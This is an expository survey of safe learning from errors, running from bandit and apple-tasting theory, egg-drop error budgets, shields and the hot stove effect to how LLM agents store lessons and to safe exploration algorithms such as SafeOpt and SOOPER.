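Both results assume that the learner finds out the right answer whatever it predicts. Often it finds out only by acting, for example by eating the mushroom. Theorists call this problem *apple tasting*. The learner makes a mistake if it eats a rotten apple or throws away a good one, but it finds out whether an apple is rotten only by eating it.

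*Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) shows that this makes the problem lopsided. If one kind of apple is rotten and all the others are good, the learner can eat everything and make at most one mistake. If only one kind is good, the worst-case number of mistakes grows like $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds. A learner can achieve this rate by eating a kind of apple only when it turns up for the $\sqrt{T}$-th time. In 10,000 rounds, at most 100 kinds can turn up 100 times, so the learner eats at most 100 rotten apples. It throws away at most 99 good apples before it tries the good kind. Only eating rotten apples does damage. A learner could avoid that damage by never eating, but it would then throw away every good apple.

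Raman and colleagues found that for every possible set of rules, the number of mistakes either stays constant or grows like $\sqrt{T}$ or $T$. In their setting, someone else decides which apple comes next. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) let the learner choose from a known set of $n$ apples and found four possibilities: the number of mistakes stays constant, grows, but no faster than $\log n$, grows about like $\sqrt{n}$, or grows like $n$.

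Choosing the order hardly helps a learner if only one kind of apple is good, but it helps a lot when safety depends on a threshold. Suppose that doses of a drug are safe up to an unknown limit. An opponent that chooses the doses from an unlimited range can force a number of mistakes proportional to the number of rounds. A learner that chooses the doses itself can start with the smallest and work upward, making only one mistake.

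### Trading errors for trials

Suppose a machine has 1,023 power levels, and every trial at or above some unknown level damages it. An engineer can repair the machine after each error. The learner wants to find the highest safe level, but working upward from the lowest level is slow.

This is the same problem as a well-known puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. Boardman (2004) solved it for any number of eggs in *The Egg-Drop Numbers*. Let $F(t,k)$ be the largest number of levels the learner can sort out with $t$ trials and $k$ errors. After the first trial it has $t-1$ trials left. If there was no damage, it still has $k$ errors and needs to search only the levels above. If there was damage, it has $k-1$ errors and needs to search only the levels below. Therefore

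$$F(t,k) = F(t-1,k) + F(t-1,k-1) + 1 = \binom{t}{1}+\binom{t}{2}+\dots+\binom{t}{k}.$$

The second equality also follows from a direct count. We can record each trial as 1 if it causes damage and 0 if it does not, and fill any unused trials with zeros. Each position of the lowest dangerous level then produces a different string of length $t$ with between one and $k$ ones, and the sum is the number of these strings.

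For 1,023 levels, the learner needs the smallest $t$ for which the sum is at least 1,023.

| Errors allowed | Trials needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| 0 | impossible |
| 1 | 1,023 |
| 2 | 45 |
| 3 | 19 |
| 4 | 13 |
| 5 | 11 |
| 10 | 10 |

With one error allowed, the learner has to test every level in turn. With two errors, it can start at level 45. If that causes damage, it has 44 trials left to test levels 1 to 44 in order. If not, it jumps to level 89, then to level 132, with each jump one level shorter than the last. With ten errors, it can test the middle of the remaining range each time, as the halving algorithm would.

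Allowing a second error saves 978 trials, while raising the limit from five errors to ten saves only one trial. A designer who cares about both damage and time would probably allow two or three errors here, and would need a strong reason to allow more than five.

A learner allowed no errors cannot test any untried level, because any of them might be dangerous. Algorithms that permit no violations therefore need a safe place to start. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) assumes that the learner already knows one safe way through the whole task, since otherwise it could not avoid unsafe states in its first episode. The learner must also know in advance which states each action can lead to, but not the probability of reaching them.

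Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum found the same trade-off in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* for a learner that can say "I don't know" and then receives the correct answer. With 1,024 possible rules, the learner may have to say this 1,023 times if it must never make a mistake, but only about 45 times if it is allowed one. This learner does have outside help, because someone else supplies the answers.

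The numbers in the table depend on two generous assumptions, that every level above a dangerous one is also dangerous and that a dangerous level always causes damage. If a dangerous level caused damage only 1% of the time, the learner would have to try each level about 300 times to have a 95% chance of noticing the danger. Working upward with one error allowed could then take about 300,000 trials.

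### When the error destroys the learner

A learner that an error would destroy must have a damage budget of zero to survive. A lone robot could still find the highest safe level by going up until it was destroyed, but it could not use the result.

A group of robots can be allowed more fatal errors than a single robot. Boardman's eggs work this way, since a broken egg is gone but the person who dropped it remembers which floor it was dropped from. If a group is willing to lose two robots, it can find the highest safe level in at most 45 trials, and a third robot can then work there. In the earlier example with ten actions, the group would lose three robots. Both figures hold only if somebody records what each robot was doing when it was destroyed and tells the others.

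A group can also run trials in parallel. With 1,023 robots, one at each power level, it would have its answer after one round but could lose every robot.

Clinical trials also spread risk over a group, and they are the main example in *The Survival Bandit Problem* (2022), by Riou, Honda and Sugiyama. In a *bandit* problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. In the survival version, the learner starts with a budget $B$, each result adds to it or subtracts from it, and the process stops if the budget reaches zero. For a trial, an ethics committee might set $B$. Later gains can make up for individual losses, but the learner can't recover once the budget runs out.

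Suppose medicine A scores +1 for 20% of patients, −1 for 2% and 0 for the rest, while medicine B scores +1 for 60%, −1 for 30% and 0 for the rest. B has the higher average, 0.30 compared with 0.18. If a trial used only one medicine and could go on forever, its chance of ruin would be $(p_-/p_+)^B$, where $p_-$ and $p_+$ are the medicine's chances of scoring −1 and +1. With a budget of $B = 3$, this is 0.1% for medicine A and 12.5% for medicine B. It is therefore better to begin with medicine A and switch to medicine B once the budget has grown.

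The learner doesn't know these probabilities at the start. Riou and colleagues recommend that it begin cautiously by staying with whatever seems to be working, explore only when it can withstand the losses, and then settle on the option with the best average. This reverses the usual advice to explore early, when the most time remains to use the findings.

Unless one of the $K$ options never loses, no policy can remove the risk of ruin entirely, because any option that sometimes loses can begin with $B$ losses in a row. If one option never loses and the budget is greater than $K-1$, a learner that always picks the option with the best average so far cannot be ruined. It loses at most about one unit on each of the other options before it moves on, similar to the single error per hazard under the rule of Castellano and colleagues.

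Riou and colleagues also proved that no policy is best for every set of options. For any policy, there is a set of options on which another policy earns more by an amount proportional to the length of the trial, because early ruin forfeits all later reward. They therefore look for a policy that no other policy can beat on some sets of options without doing worse on others. *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods* (2024) instead combines reward and ruin in a single objective, in which someone must choose how much weight to give to avoiding ruin.

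### A fixed number of failures

Engineers face a similar problem when they tune a machine by experiment. In *Bayesian optimization*, a program uses the trials so far to build a statistical model that predicts the result of each untried setting and how uncertain that prediction is. The program then uses the model to choose the next trial.

Failures are less informative than successes here. If a robot crashes, the engineers may have to stop the experiment before they can measure anything, so the program learns only that the setting failed. *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints* (2020) uses a model that can learn from such yes-or-no labels alongside ordinary measurements. A simple alternative is to give every crash a fixed bad score. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) still describes steering away from the crash region without measurements from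 crashes as the main challenge.

In *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures*, Marco, von Rohr and colleagues (2020) give a program $T$ trials and a budget of $B$ failures. They compare this to a child who falls off a bicycle several times while learning to ride. A program that must never fail stays close to known settings and may miss better ones elsewhere.

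Their program requires each new setting to have a minimum predicted probability of success, which it adjusts between 1% and 99%. After a failure it raises this minimum, and the fewer failures it has left, the more it raises it. Otherwise it gradually lowers the minimum, faster when it has many failures left for few trials. It therefore tends to take risks early, when finding a new safe region is most useful. A survival bandit should do the opposite, because early losses could end the whole process, whereas this program can continue safely after its last permitted failure.

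On a standard six-dimensional test problem with 100 trials and 10 permitted failures, a newer method kept 90% of its trials safe on average, compared with 68% and 61% for two earlier methods. It also came closer to the best safe setting. On a harder ten-dimensional problem, only 28% of its trials were safe, compared with 15% and 16% for the earlier methods, and all three ended far from the optimum.

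The program can exceed its failure budget. Once it has used the budget up, it tries only settings that it predicts have at least a 99% chance of success. Even if those predictions are correct, 50 more trials at exactly 99% carry a 39% chance of at least one more failure. That may be acceptable for broken drill bits, one of the examples Marco and colleagues give, but they say that safety-critical uses need methods that allow no failures.

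## Is one mistake enough to prevent a second?

Under the rule of Castellano and colleagues, a learner drops an action the first time it causes damage, so it never repeats a mistake. The rule works because their learner always notices the damage, knows which action caused it, faces the same few actions every time, and never forgets. Other learners can fail to meet any one of these conditions while meeting the rest.

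A learner may not notice the harm. When the cleaning robot wipes away the penciled phone number, it earns its usual reward for wiping, so it will wipe away the next number too.

A learner may also blame the wrong action. Suppose a robot drives onto a slippery ramp that leads off the table, where neither braking nor steering has any effect. Its last action before the fall was to steer left, but blocking that action won't help, because the mistake was to drive onto the ramp. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, describe an abstract version of this problem, a chain of states in which every action leads one step closer to disaster. A learner that marks unsafe moves backward from the damage, like that of Castellano and colleagues, would eventually find the cause. But if the ramp has nine positions with two useless actions each, and the robot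 updates its marks only as it moves, it falls 19 times before it learns to avoid the ramp, twice for each position and once more for the move onto the ramp. If somebody told it the cause after the first fall, it would fall only once.

A learner can draw too narrow or too broad a lesson from a mistake. A robot that falls off a wooden table may learn to avoid only that table's edge, and then drive off the next table. Or it may learn to avoid all wooden surfaces, and then fail to clean a wooden floor.

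Finally, the learner has to retain the lesson. A robot that loses its memory when someone changes its battery will make the same mistake again. Neural networks can lose a lesson more gradually, as later training overwrites it.

### A shared table of catastrophes

Shperberg and colleagues built about the simplest possible way for agents to remember their mistakes. Their agents face a series of tasks in nearly the same environment. Some pairs of a state and an action are catastrophic, such as driving into the car in front. These pairs are the same for every task, but no agent knows them at the start. Whenever an agent takes a catastrophic action $a$ in state $s$, the pair $(s,a)$ goes into a table.

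The table works as a *shield*, a component that blocks harmful actions before the agent carries them out. Let $\mathcal{S}(s,a)$ be 0 if the pair is in the table and 1 if it is not. If the agent's own policy would choose action $a$ with probability $\pi(a\mid s)$, the shielded policy chooses it with probability

$$\pi^{\mathcal{S}}(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)\,\mathcal{S}(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s)\,\mathcal{S}(s,a')}.$$

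Suppose the cleaning robot on square ten would move left with probability 0.5, wipe with probability 0.3 and move right with probability 0.2. Once "square ten, move right" is in the table, these become 0.625, 0.375 and 0.

Once an error is in the table, no agent can repeat it, and if every entry is correct, the shield never blocks a safe action. All agents can use the same table, so a group of any size makes at most one error per catastrophic pair, as long as each new entry reaches the other agents before they act. The table also doesn't depend on the agent's goal, so it remains valid when the task changes.

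The guarantee has one gap. If the table contains every action available in some state, the agent falls back on a default policy, which may have to repeat one of the errors.

The method makes three assumptions. The first is that the environment is discrete, so exactly the same state can occur again. A robot that measures its position to a hundredth of a millimeter is almost never in the same state twice, so its table would almost never block anything.

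The second assumption, that the table fits in memory, is the easiest to relax. A data structure called a Bloom filter can store the table compactly and never loses an entry, though it sometimes blocks a safe action. Shperberg and colleagues also suggest deleting entries that rarely come up, but this would remove the guarantee for rare hazards.

The third assumption, which Shperberg and colleagues call a strong one, is that the agent learns which action was catastrophic. They suggest two ways to meet it. Engineers could run a simulator backward from the accident to the last point where the agent could have avoided it. If accidents are rare, human experts could investigate each one, as they do after plane crashes. But investigations take time, and the other agents keep acting in the meantime.

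### What the table achieved

In the experiments, an agent had to cross a small grid to reach a goal. Reaching the goal earned it 10 points. Stepping on lava lost it 1,000 points and ended the attempt. About 94% of the grids had no lava, and the others had one of $2\times10^{25}$ possible arrangements, a few of them common and most extremely rare. The agent couldn't see the lava, but it received a label for the current arrangement. It could learn that a tile was deadly under one label, but it couldn't use this to predict which tiles were deadly under another. Shperberg and colleagues chose this design to represent unrelated hazards, such as a dog in the road and a patch of ice.

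They added the table to PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and compared it with plain PPO and three methods designed for safety. In five runs each, the version with the table never repeated an error, while every other algorithm repeated at least one within the first 200 episodes. It was also the only one to converge quickly on the best route, though CPO, one of the safety methods, settled on a fairly good one. Another safety method, WCSAC, made fewer errors than the version with the table, but only because it had almost stopped moving.

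Plain PPO also stopped moving in most runs. Shperberg and colleagues suspect that it lost 1,000 points so often that it learned to avoid any movement. An agent that is never penalized twice for the same error has less reason to stop moving, so here the shield made the agent more willing to move as well as safer.

Ten agents learning at once found the best route about ten times faster with a shared table than with separate ones, and made fewer errors in total. In a third test, the goal could be in any of three corners and every tile had a 0.5% chance of lava. Only the agent with the table learned to reach the goals, after 30,000 steps on average and 50,000 at worst. The other agents learned to stay where they were.

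The grid meets all three assumptions by design, so these results show how much a perfect memory of past errors helps when the agent doesn't have to work out what caused them. Lava only ends an episode, so each agent survives its first error and can use the lesson itself.

### A shield that generalizes

An alternative is to train a classifier on the recorded errors to predict which actions are catastrophic. If a robot has slipped off a table at 914 mm, the classifier can also block the same action at 915 mm, where the robot has never been. It also stays the same size however many errors it learns from.

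A classifier trained on the robot's past drives can still permit a repeat error. Training fits all the examples as well as possible overall, but doesn't guarantee that the classifier gets any particular one right. If the robot has driven safely at 913 mm a thousand times and slipped once at 914 mm, a classifier whose predictions change smoothly may treat 914 mm as safe. It may also err in the other direction and block the robot at 890 mm, where nothing can go wrong.

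Shperberg and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a hybrid that uses a table for known errors and a classifier for similar ones. The table would restore the guarantee against exact repeats. But exact repeats almost never happen in a continuous environment, so preventing a second mistake there would still depend on which errors the classifier treats as similar.

### The hot stove effect

A learner can also learn too much from one failure. Mark Twain's cat sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on one again, not even a cold one. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the *hot stove effect* and used it to explain why people and organizations often seem averse to risk. They may have stopped trying whatever turned out badly, without having any particular dislike of risk.

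For example, suppose a robot has a cleaning method that earns 5 points every time. A new method earns 10 points 60% of the time and nothing otherwise, so it averages 6. The robot tries the new method first and keeps using it as long as the method's average so far is at least 5.

The first attempt has a 40% chance of earning nothing. The robot's average for the new method is then 0, so it returns to the reliable one and never finds out that the new one is better. If the first attempt succeeds, the robot continues with the new method, but gives up as soon as failures outnumber successes. Counting a failure on the first attempt, the chance that the robot eventually settles on the worse method for good is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds.

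Overestimating the new method is an error that corrects itself. If the method succeeded only 40% of the time, a robot might get lucky in its first few attempts, but it would keep trying and eventually find out. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* describes the general pattern, in which learners that avoid whatever they believe to be bad correct their overestimates but not their underestimates. Some bias remains even if they choose the apparently worse option less often instead of dropping it.

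*A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship* applies the idea to company founders. After a devastating loss, a founder may take a salaried job and never learn whether a second company would have done better.

Fast learners are especially prone to this. *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* uses a standard model in which the learner's estimate $Q$ of an option changes after each reward $r$ according to $Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha(r-Q)$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Suppose the robot has the correct estimate of 6 for the new method, and its next attempt gets a reward of 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate falls to 5.4 and the robot still prefers the new method. With a rate of 0.5, it falls to 3 and the robot switches. The effect is also strong in learners that nearly always choose whatever currently looks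 best.

This creates a dilemma for anyone who wants an agent to learn from one failure, because that requires a high learning rate. One way out is to design the agent to learn a lasting lesson from a single bad result only when that result is conclusive. If safe actions never cause falls, one fall proves that an action is unsafe, so the agent can learn from it at once. One attempt without a reward proves very little about a method's average reward, so the agent can learn gradually as such results accumulate.

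More information helps too. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* lists several things that make the effect more or less likely, including whether the learner finds out what the other option would have led to and whether it can take precautions, such as turning off the stove.

The cat probably loses little by staying off cold stoves. An animal that avoided everything it had eaten before an illness might starve.

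### How a rat learns from one bad meal

Before falling ill, a rat has usually tasted, seen and heard many things, any of which might seem to be the cause. In *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning* (Garcia and Koelling, 1966), rats drank saccharin-flavored water from a spout, and each lick set off a light and a noise. The experimenters made one group ill after drinking, with radiation or a lithium injection, and gave another group foot shocks. They then tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been ill avoided mainly the taste, while the shocked rats avoided mainly the light and noise.

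That experiment alone does not show learning from a single trial. Domjan (2015) recounts in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* that it used several trials and had no control groups. Illness might also have made the rats temporarily wary of all new tastes, even if they had not linked it to the saccharin. Miller and Domjan found that illness does cause such wariness, though it was gone six hours later.

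In 1981 they ruled out this explanation with an experiment that gave each rat one trial. Each rat encountered either a flash of light or the taste of saccharin, followed by illness, a shock or a harmless injection. The next day, the rats that had been ill received a shock, and the shocked rats received lithium to make them ill, so both groups had experienced illness and shock. On the sixth day, the rats that had experienced the light before the shock, or the taste before the illness, almost completely avoided the spout that produced that light or taste. Rats that had experienced the light before the illness, or the taste before the shock, showed no sign of having learned anything.

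Rats can learn to avoid a taste even when the illness comes four to six hours later. According to Domjan, nobody has found learning over such long delays in other situations. Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025) report in *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback* that mice connect a delayed illness with a new flavor but not with a familiar one, and that the brain reactivates its representation of the flavor after the meal. Fleming, Pauli and colleagues (2026) found in *A cholinergic eligibility trace facilitates amygdala plasticity in flavour avoidance learning* that acetylcholine, a signaling chemical in the brain, helps the animal link the new food with the later illness.

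One trial is enough for the rat because its brain has already excluded most possible causes. The rat is like a learner that knows the correct rule is one of only a few. The drawback is that the rat did not learn when a light came before the illness. If lights did predict poisoning, it would probably need many more bad meals to find out, assuming it survived the first.

### Where a language-model agent keeps its lessons

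An AI agent built on a large language model consists of the model and software that lets it use tools such as a web browser. The model's numerical parameters (its *weights*) normally stay fixed after training. At each step the model reads its *context*, a text that includes the task and what has happened so far. If the agent makes a mistake and corrects it, the context includes the correction too. But when the next session begins with an empty context, the agent is as likely as before to make the same mistake.

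Developers can retain a lesson in three ways.

- They can keep notes in a file that the agent reads before every task. People can read and edit such notes, and they work with any model. But they take up space in the context, and the agent has to decide which ones apply.
- They can keep a larger store of lessons and *retrieve* only those that resemble the current task. This saves space, but a lesson is useless if the search doesn't find it.
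- They can train the model further, so that the lesson is in its weights. This takes up no space in the context, but it requires more computing power and the lesson is harder to inspect. Training can also damage other abilities.

Most of the errors in the experiments below are task failures, such as a wrong answer to a research question or a shopping task that ends without a purchase. The experimenters can run these tasks again, so the experiments measure how well a lesson lasts and provide only indirect evidence about irreversible harm.

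*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026) tests a method called Self-Direction, which stores lessons in weights. After a failure, the agent reviews what it did and writes up to 24 short examples of better behavior. The software then uses them to train an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that leaves the original model unchanged. Training takes about a minute and a half. Each lesson gets its own adapter, and the software later finds a suitable one by comparing task descriptions.

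Kansal and colleagues' main agent used Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. They collected 185 tasks it had failed: 101 research questions from the benchmark GAIA, 44 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, and 40 tasks from Claw-Eval, which uses simulated email, calendars and business services. The agent then faced each task three more times, with up to two full attempts each time. The base agent retried without a stored lesson. The counts below follow from the percentages they report.

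| Of 185 tasks failed before | Base agent | Self-Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Solved at the first new encounter | 42 | 52 |
| Also solved at the second | 22 | 40 |
| Also solved at the third | 18 | 35 |

When the agent with Self-Direction repaired a mistake, the repair still held at the second encounter in 76.9% of cases and through the third in 67.3%, compared with 52.4% and 42.9% for the base agent. Repairs are therefore much more likely to last with a stored lesson, but these percentages exclude every task that the agent failed at the first new encounter. Of all 185 tasks, the agent with Self-Direction failed 150 at least once more.

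The benefit also varied between benchmarks. On GAIA, 20 of 28 repairs lasted through all three encounters, compared with 7 of 22 for the base agent. On Terminal-Bench, the rates were nearly the same, at 7 of 13 and 6 of 12 for the base agent.

On all 165 GAIA tasks, Self-Direction raised the success rate from 38.8% to 55.8%. Retrying alone would have produced part of that improvement, since three attempts without any lesson solved 49.7%. Storing reflections in adapter weights worked 10.3 percentage points better than putting them in the context. The lessons also transferred to some extent to harder tasks. With adapters trained only on easier GAIA tasks, the agent solved 51.2% of 86 harder ones, compared with 43% when it had two attempts and no adapters. But the agent did worse with the wrong adapter than with none.

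In the standard procedure, the unchanged model makes the first attempt at every task, and the software loads an adapter only after that attempt fails. This order protects the model's existing abilities, but it is wrong for preventing harm, because if the failure were irreversible, the adapter would load too late to prevent it.

### Failures that keep coming back

Another way to measure repetition is to look for similar failures across different tasks. *DeepEdu-F* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) did this with an agent built on Qwen3-4B, a small model, on 500 financial calculation tasks. After each task, the agent could add lessons to a *playbook*, a set of notes it read before the next task. It failed 142 tasks, judged against the correct answers. Of these failures, 115 (81%) were followed by at least one related failure later in the run, 73 by at least five, and 17 by at least twenty.

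Two failures counted as related if the model's descriptions of the error and its cause had a similarity score above 0.8 out of 1. All the tasks were financial calculations, so some descriptions may have been similar because of their subject. There was also no comparison run without lessons, so we can't tell from the 81% how many failures the playbook prevented. Still, the figure suggests that writing down a lesson after each failure was far from enough to prevent related ones.

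Adding more lessons can even lower an agent's accuracy. In a second run, on a task of labeling financial text, Nguyen and colleagues let the agent add notes to its playbook but never change or delete them. Its accuracy on separate test questions peaked at 56.95% after 150 training steps. By step 1,000 the playbook had 919 entries and accuracy had fallen to 6.85%, with the agent giving no recognizable final answer in 72% of cases. When the agent could also revise, merge and delete notes, and was shown related earlier failures as it analyzed a new one, its final accuracy on this task was 59.7%, compared with 53.6% for the add-only version at its best checkpoint.

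### When the lesson itself is wrong

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, collected 355 failures that memory might have caused. In each case, an agent with memory failed a task that it had solved three times out of three without memory. The tasks included simulated housework, crafting and customer service, and the agent used the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash with several memory systems.

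Another language model compared the runs and traced 52% of the failures to a lesson the agent followed. In 70 cases the lesson was wrong, in 41 it was correct but didn't apply, in 45 the agent misused it, and in the remaining 28 the agent overlooked a better one. According to one wrong lesson, a task involving a lamp was finished once an object was next to the lit lamp, but the record of the run that produced the lesson contradicted this.

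Lee and colleagues explain the wrong lessons as an attribution problem. The memory system is told only whether a run succeeded or failed, so it has to guess which of many actions made the difference. Their own system links each lesson to the full record of the run, and has the agent check that record when a lesson is unclear, conflicts with another, or comes from a failure. The average score was 90.2 with this system, 87.0 with the same lessons but no records, and 79.5 with no memory.

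When an agent with memory fails, the memory isn't always the cause. When Lee and colleagues reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it had solved in most earlier runs, compared with 4.5% when it had linked lessons.

An agent can also relearn a wrong lesson after someone deletes it. Suppose an agent follows a rule to always buy the cheapest product, and the software stores a record of what it did. If someone deletes the rule, the agent may later read the record and infer the rule again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this *error reproduction*. To prevent it, they keep the records but write new guidance for each task and discard that guidance afterward.

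Wang and colleagues compared discarding guidance with storing it for later use, testing three models on household, shopping and science tasks over ten rounds of learning. Llama-4-Scout succeeded on 54.7% of household tasks when the guidance was discarded and 26.7% when it was stored. The gap was much smaller for the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, at 96.0% and 92.7%. Both models also did better on shopping tasks when the guidance was discarded. These results show that stored rules can do harm. The evidence that errors in the records produce further errors is weaker, because the study found only a statistical association between earlier rules and later ones.

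A lesson can be correct for some situations and still do harm in most others. "If repeated searches find nothing, broaden the search" is good advice only for an agent that is finding nothing. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shopping agent built on the small model Qwen3.5-9B that had learned several rules for recovering from failures. The agent found a product that met the customer's request, but it kept comparing alternatives and never bought anything.

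The full playbook raised the agent's average shopping score from 0.186 to 0.335. But when Ji and colleagues removed the lessons about failures, the score rose further, to 0.391. They then tried a monitor that shows the agent up to five matching lessons only when it detects a sign of failure, such as a repeated action. With this monitor and a fixed set of lessons, the score was 0.364, but it fell to 0.296 when the agent also had all the lessons in its context from the start.

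To test whether the monitor's advice caused the improvement, Ji and colleagues copied the agent's state at 200 points where the monitor had intervened, then ran the agent from each point both with and without the advice. The agent recovered from the problem in 60.5% of cases with the advice and 33.5% without it.

This arrangement suits failures that develop slowly, such as a search going in circles. It would not help an agent that is about to delete the only copy of a file, because the first sign of failure may be that the file is gone. To prevent that, a monitor has to compare each proposed action with past errors before the agent acts, as the table of Shperberg and colleagues does. But the agent will rarely face the same file and command again, so the monitor also needs a reliable way to tell which new actions are similar enough to block.

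## How far can a learner explore from what it knows to be safe?

A shield permits every action it has no reason to block. A learner can instead take only actions it can show to be safe. It starts from a few actions or states known to be safe and widens this *safe set* as it learns.

Suppose the cleaning robot is on a long table that becomes more slippery in places. A sensor measures grip, and the robot slides off the table if its grip falls below a threshold $h$. The robot adds a new position $s$ to its safe set if, for some position $s'$ already in the set,

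$$\ell(s') - L\,d(s,s') \ge h.$$

Here $\ell(s')$ is the lower confidence bound on grip at $s'$, which means the true grip there is almost certainly at least this high. The distance between the two positions is $d(s,s')$, and $L$, the *Lipschitz constant*, is the most that grip can change per unit of distance.

Let $L$ be 2 per meter and $h$ be 0. If the lower bound on grip at the start is 1.0, grip can't fall below 0 within 0.5 m, so the robot may go that far. There it measures again and gets a bound of 0.6, so it may go another 0.3 m. These numbers fit a table on which grip falls steadily by 0.8 per meter and reaches zero at 1.25 m. If the bounds are exact, each step covers at most 40% of the remaining distance, so the robot keeps getting closer to the zero-grip point without reaching it. If it can measure grip only to within 0.1, it stops about 12 cm short of that point.

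The engineer in the power-level puzzle could not try anything new without risking an error, because a safe trial showed only that it had done no damage. The robot's sensor also measures how much grip is left, so each safe step is evidence about the next one.

### From single choices to round trips

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) presents SafeOpt, an algorithm built on this rule. SafeOpt is a form of Bayesian optimization that uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that assumes similar options have similar values. It considers the safe options that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set, and tries the one whose value is most uncertain. If its assumptions hold, then with high probability every trial is safe and SafeOpt comes close to the best option it can safely reach. A survey, *Safe Learning and Optimization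 Techniques* (2021), describes this as a search with zero allowed failures and lists eight successors.

One test of SafeOpt used film ratings. A recommendation counted as unsafe if the user rated the film below the average of all ratings. For a user who had given *Return of the Jedi* top marks, SafeOpt's first four recommendations were all safe, while an algorithm without the safety rule made an unsafe recommendation, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, on its fourth try. SafeOpt did make unsafe recommendations to some users, but very rarely.

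SafeOpt can try any safe option at any time, but a robot may have to pass through other states to reach a new one. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) therefore admit a state only if it is safe and the agent can get there from the safe set and return through safe states. They assume that the agent knows where each move leads. With high probability, their algorithm explores everything it can safely reach, to a chosen accuracy, without an unsafe step.

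One experiment simulated a rover on 120 by 70 meters of real Martian terrain, with a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover could not leave. The rover explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds. Without the requirement to keep a way back, it soon got stuck in a state with no safe way onward. When it ignored the slope limit, it crossed the crater's rim and eventually attempted an unsafe move.

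Later work relaxes the assumptions or reduces the computation. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) covers moves with random outcomes, and allows a state only if the agent can safely reach it and return despite the randomness. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) replace the Gaussian process, whose computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements, with a weighted average of nearby measurements. Their algorithm uses this average to predict the value of each square on a map, so adding a measurement always takes the same time. Assuming that $L$ and the result of every move are known, they prove that with high probability the agent never enters an unsafe state and ends up with a nearly optimal policy among the safe ones.

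On a 40-by-40 map of Martian terrain, Murali and colleagues' algorithm explored in 0.79 seconds without an unsafe move. An earlier method based on Gaussian processes took 10.73 seconds and made one unsafe move. The new method was clearly faster, but a difference of one unsafe move is weak evidence that it is safer. Murali and colleagues also report that their algorithm certified 1,979 safe states, compared with 674 for the earlier method, but 1,979 cannot be a count of different squares because the map has only 1,600.

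### Falling back on a cautious policy

Keeping track of every safe state becomes impractical when a state consists of many measurements. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from a policy that is safe but not very good, which engineers can obtain from a simulator or recorded data. Their algorithm, SOOPER, uses this policy as a fallback.

Before each action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, the learner checks whether

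$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t Q(s_t,a_t) < d.$$

Here $c_{<t}$ is the cost so far, $d$ is the cost limit, and $Q$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking this action and then following the fallback policy. The factor $\gamma^t$ discounts later costs. Ignoring the discount, suppose the limit is 10 and the learner has incurred a cost of 4. It may take the action if $Q$ is 5, but it switches to the fallback policy if $Q$ is 7. The learner can therefore try actions that the fallback policy never would, as long as it can still switch to that policy in time to stay within the limit.

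The learner also practices in its own model of the environment. A practice run ends when the fallback policy would take over, and the learner gets credit only for what that policy would be sure to earn from there. This teaches it to avoid triggering the fallback wherever it can safely earn more. As the model improves, the cost estimates become less pessimistic and the fallback takes over less often.

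Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, while the average regret per episode shrinks toward zero. Because the limit applies to expected cost, a single run can still end in a crash. The method also needs resets between episodes. Wendl and colleagues list learning without resets and stricter limits on particular states as open problems.

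In five simulated tasks, SOOPER used a fallback policy obtained under slightly wrong physics. It stayed within the cost limit throughout and performed at least as well as any other method that stayed within the limit. SOOPER was then used to train a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tires. In five repetitions, the car stayed within the limit and ended with roughly twice the reward of the fallback policy.

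A learner that starts with a strictly safe policy can stay within its limits on expected cost while it learns. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) show in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that it doesn't need to know that policy's exact costs. If it has to find such a policy first, it exceeds the limits, but the total excess doesn't grow the longer it runs.

### Committing or abstaining

The simplest fallback is to do nothing. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study a learner that has this option and no mentor to ask. In each round it sees a situation $x$, described by $n$ numbers, and either *commits*, by following a policy it already has, or *abstains*. Abstaining always earns 0 points. Committing earns at most 1 point, but the possible loss is unlimited. The learner sees the result of committing only if it commits, so it learns nothing when it abstains.

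The most familiar situation is at zero, and the existing policy does well there. The distance $\lVert x\rVert$ from zero measures how unfamiliar a situation $x$ is. The reward for committing varies by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Regret is how much less reward the learner gets than one that always makes the better choice.

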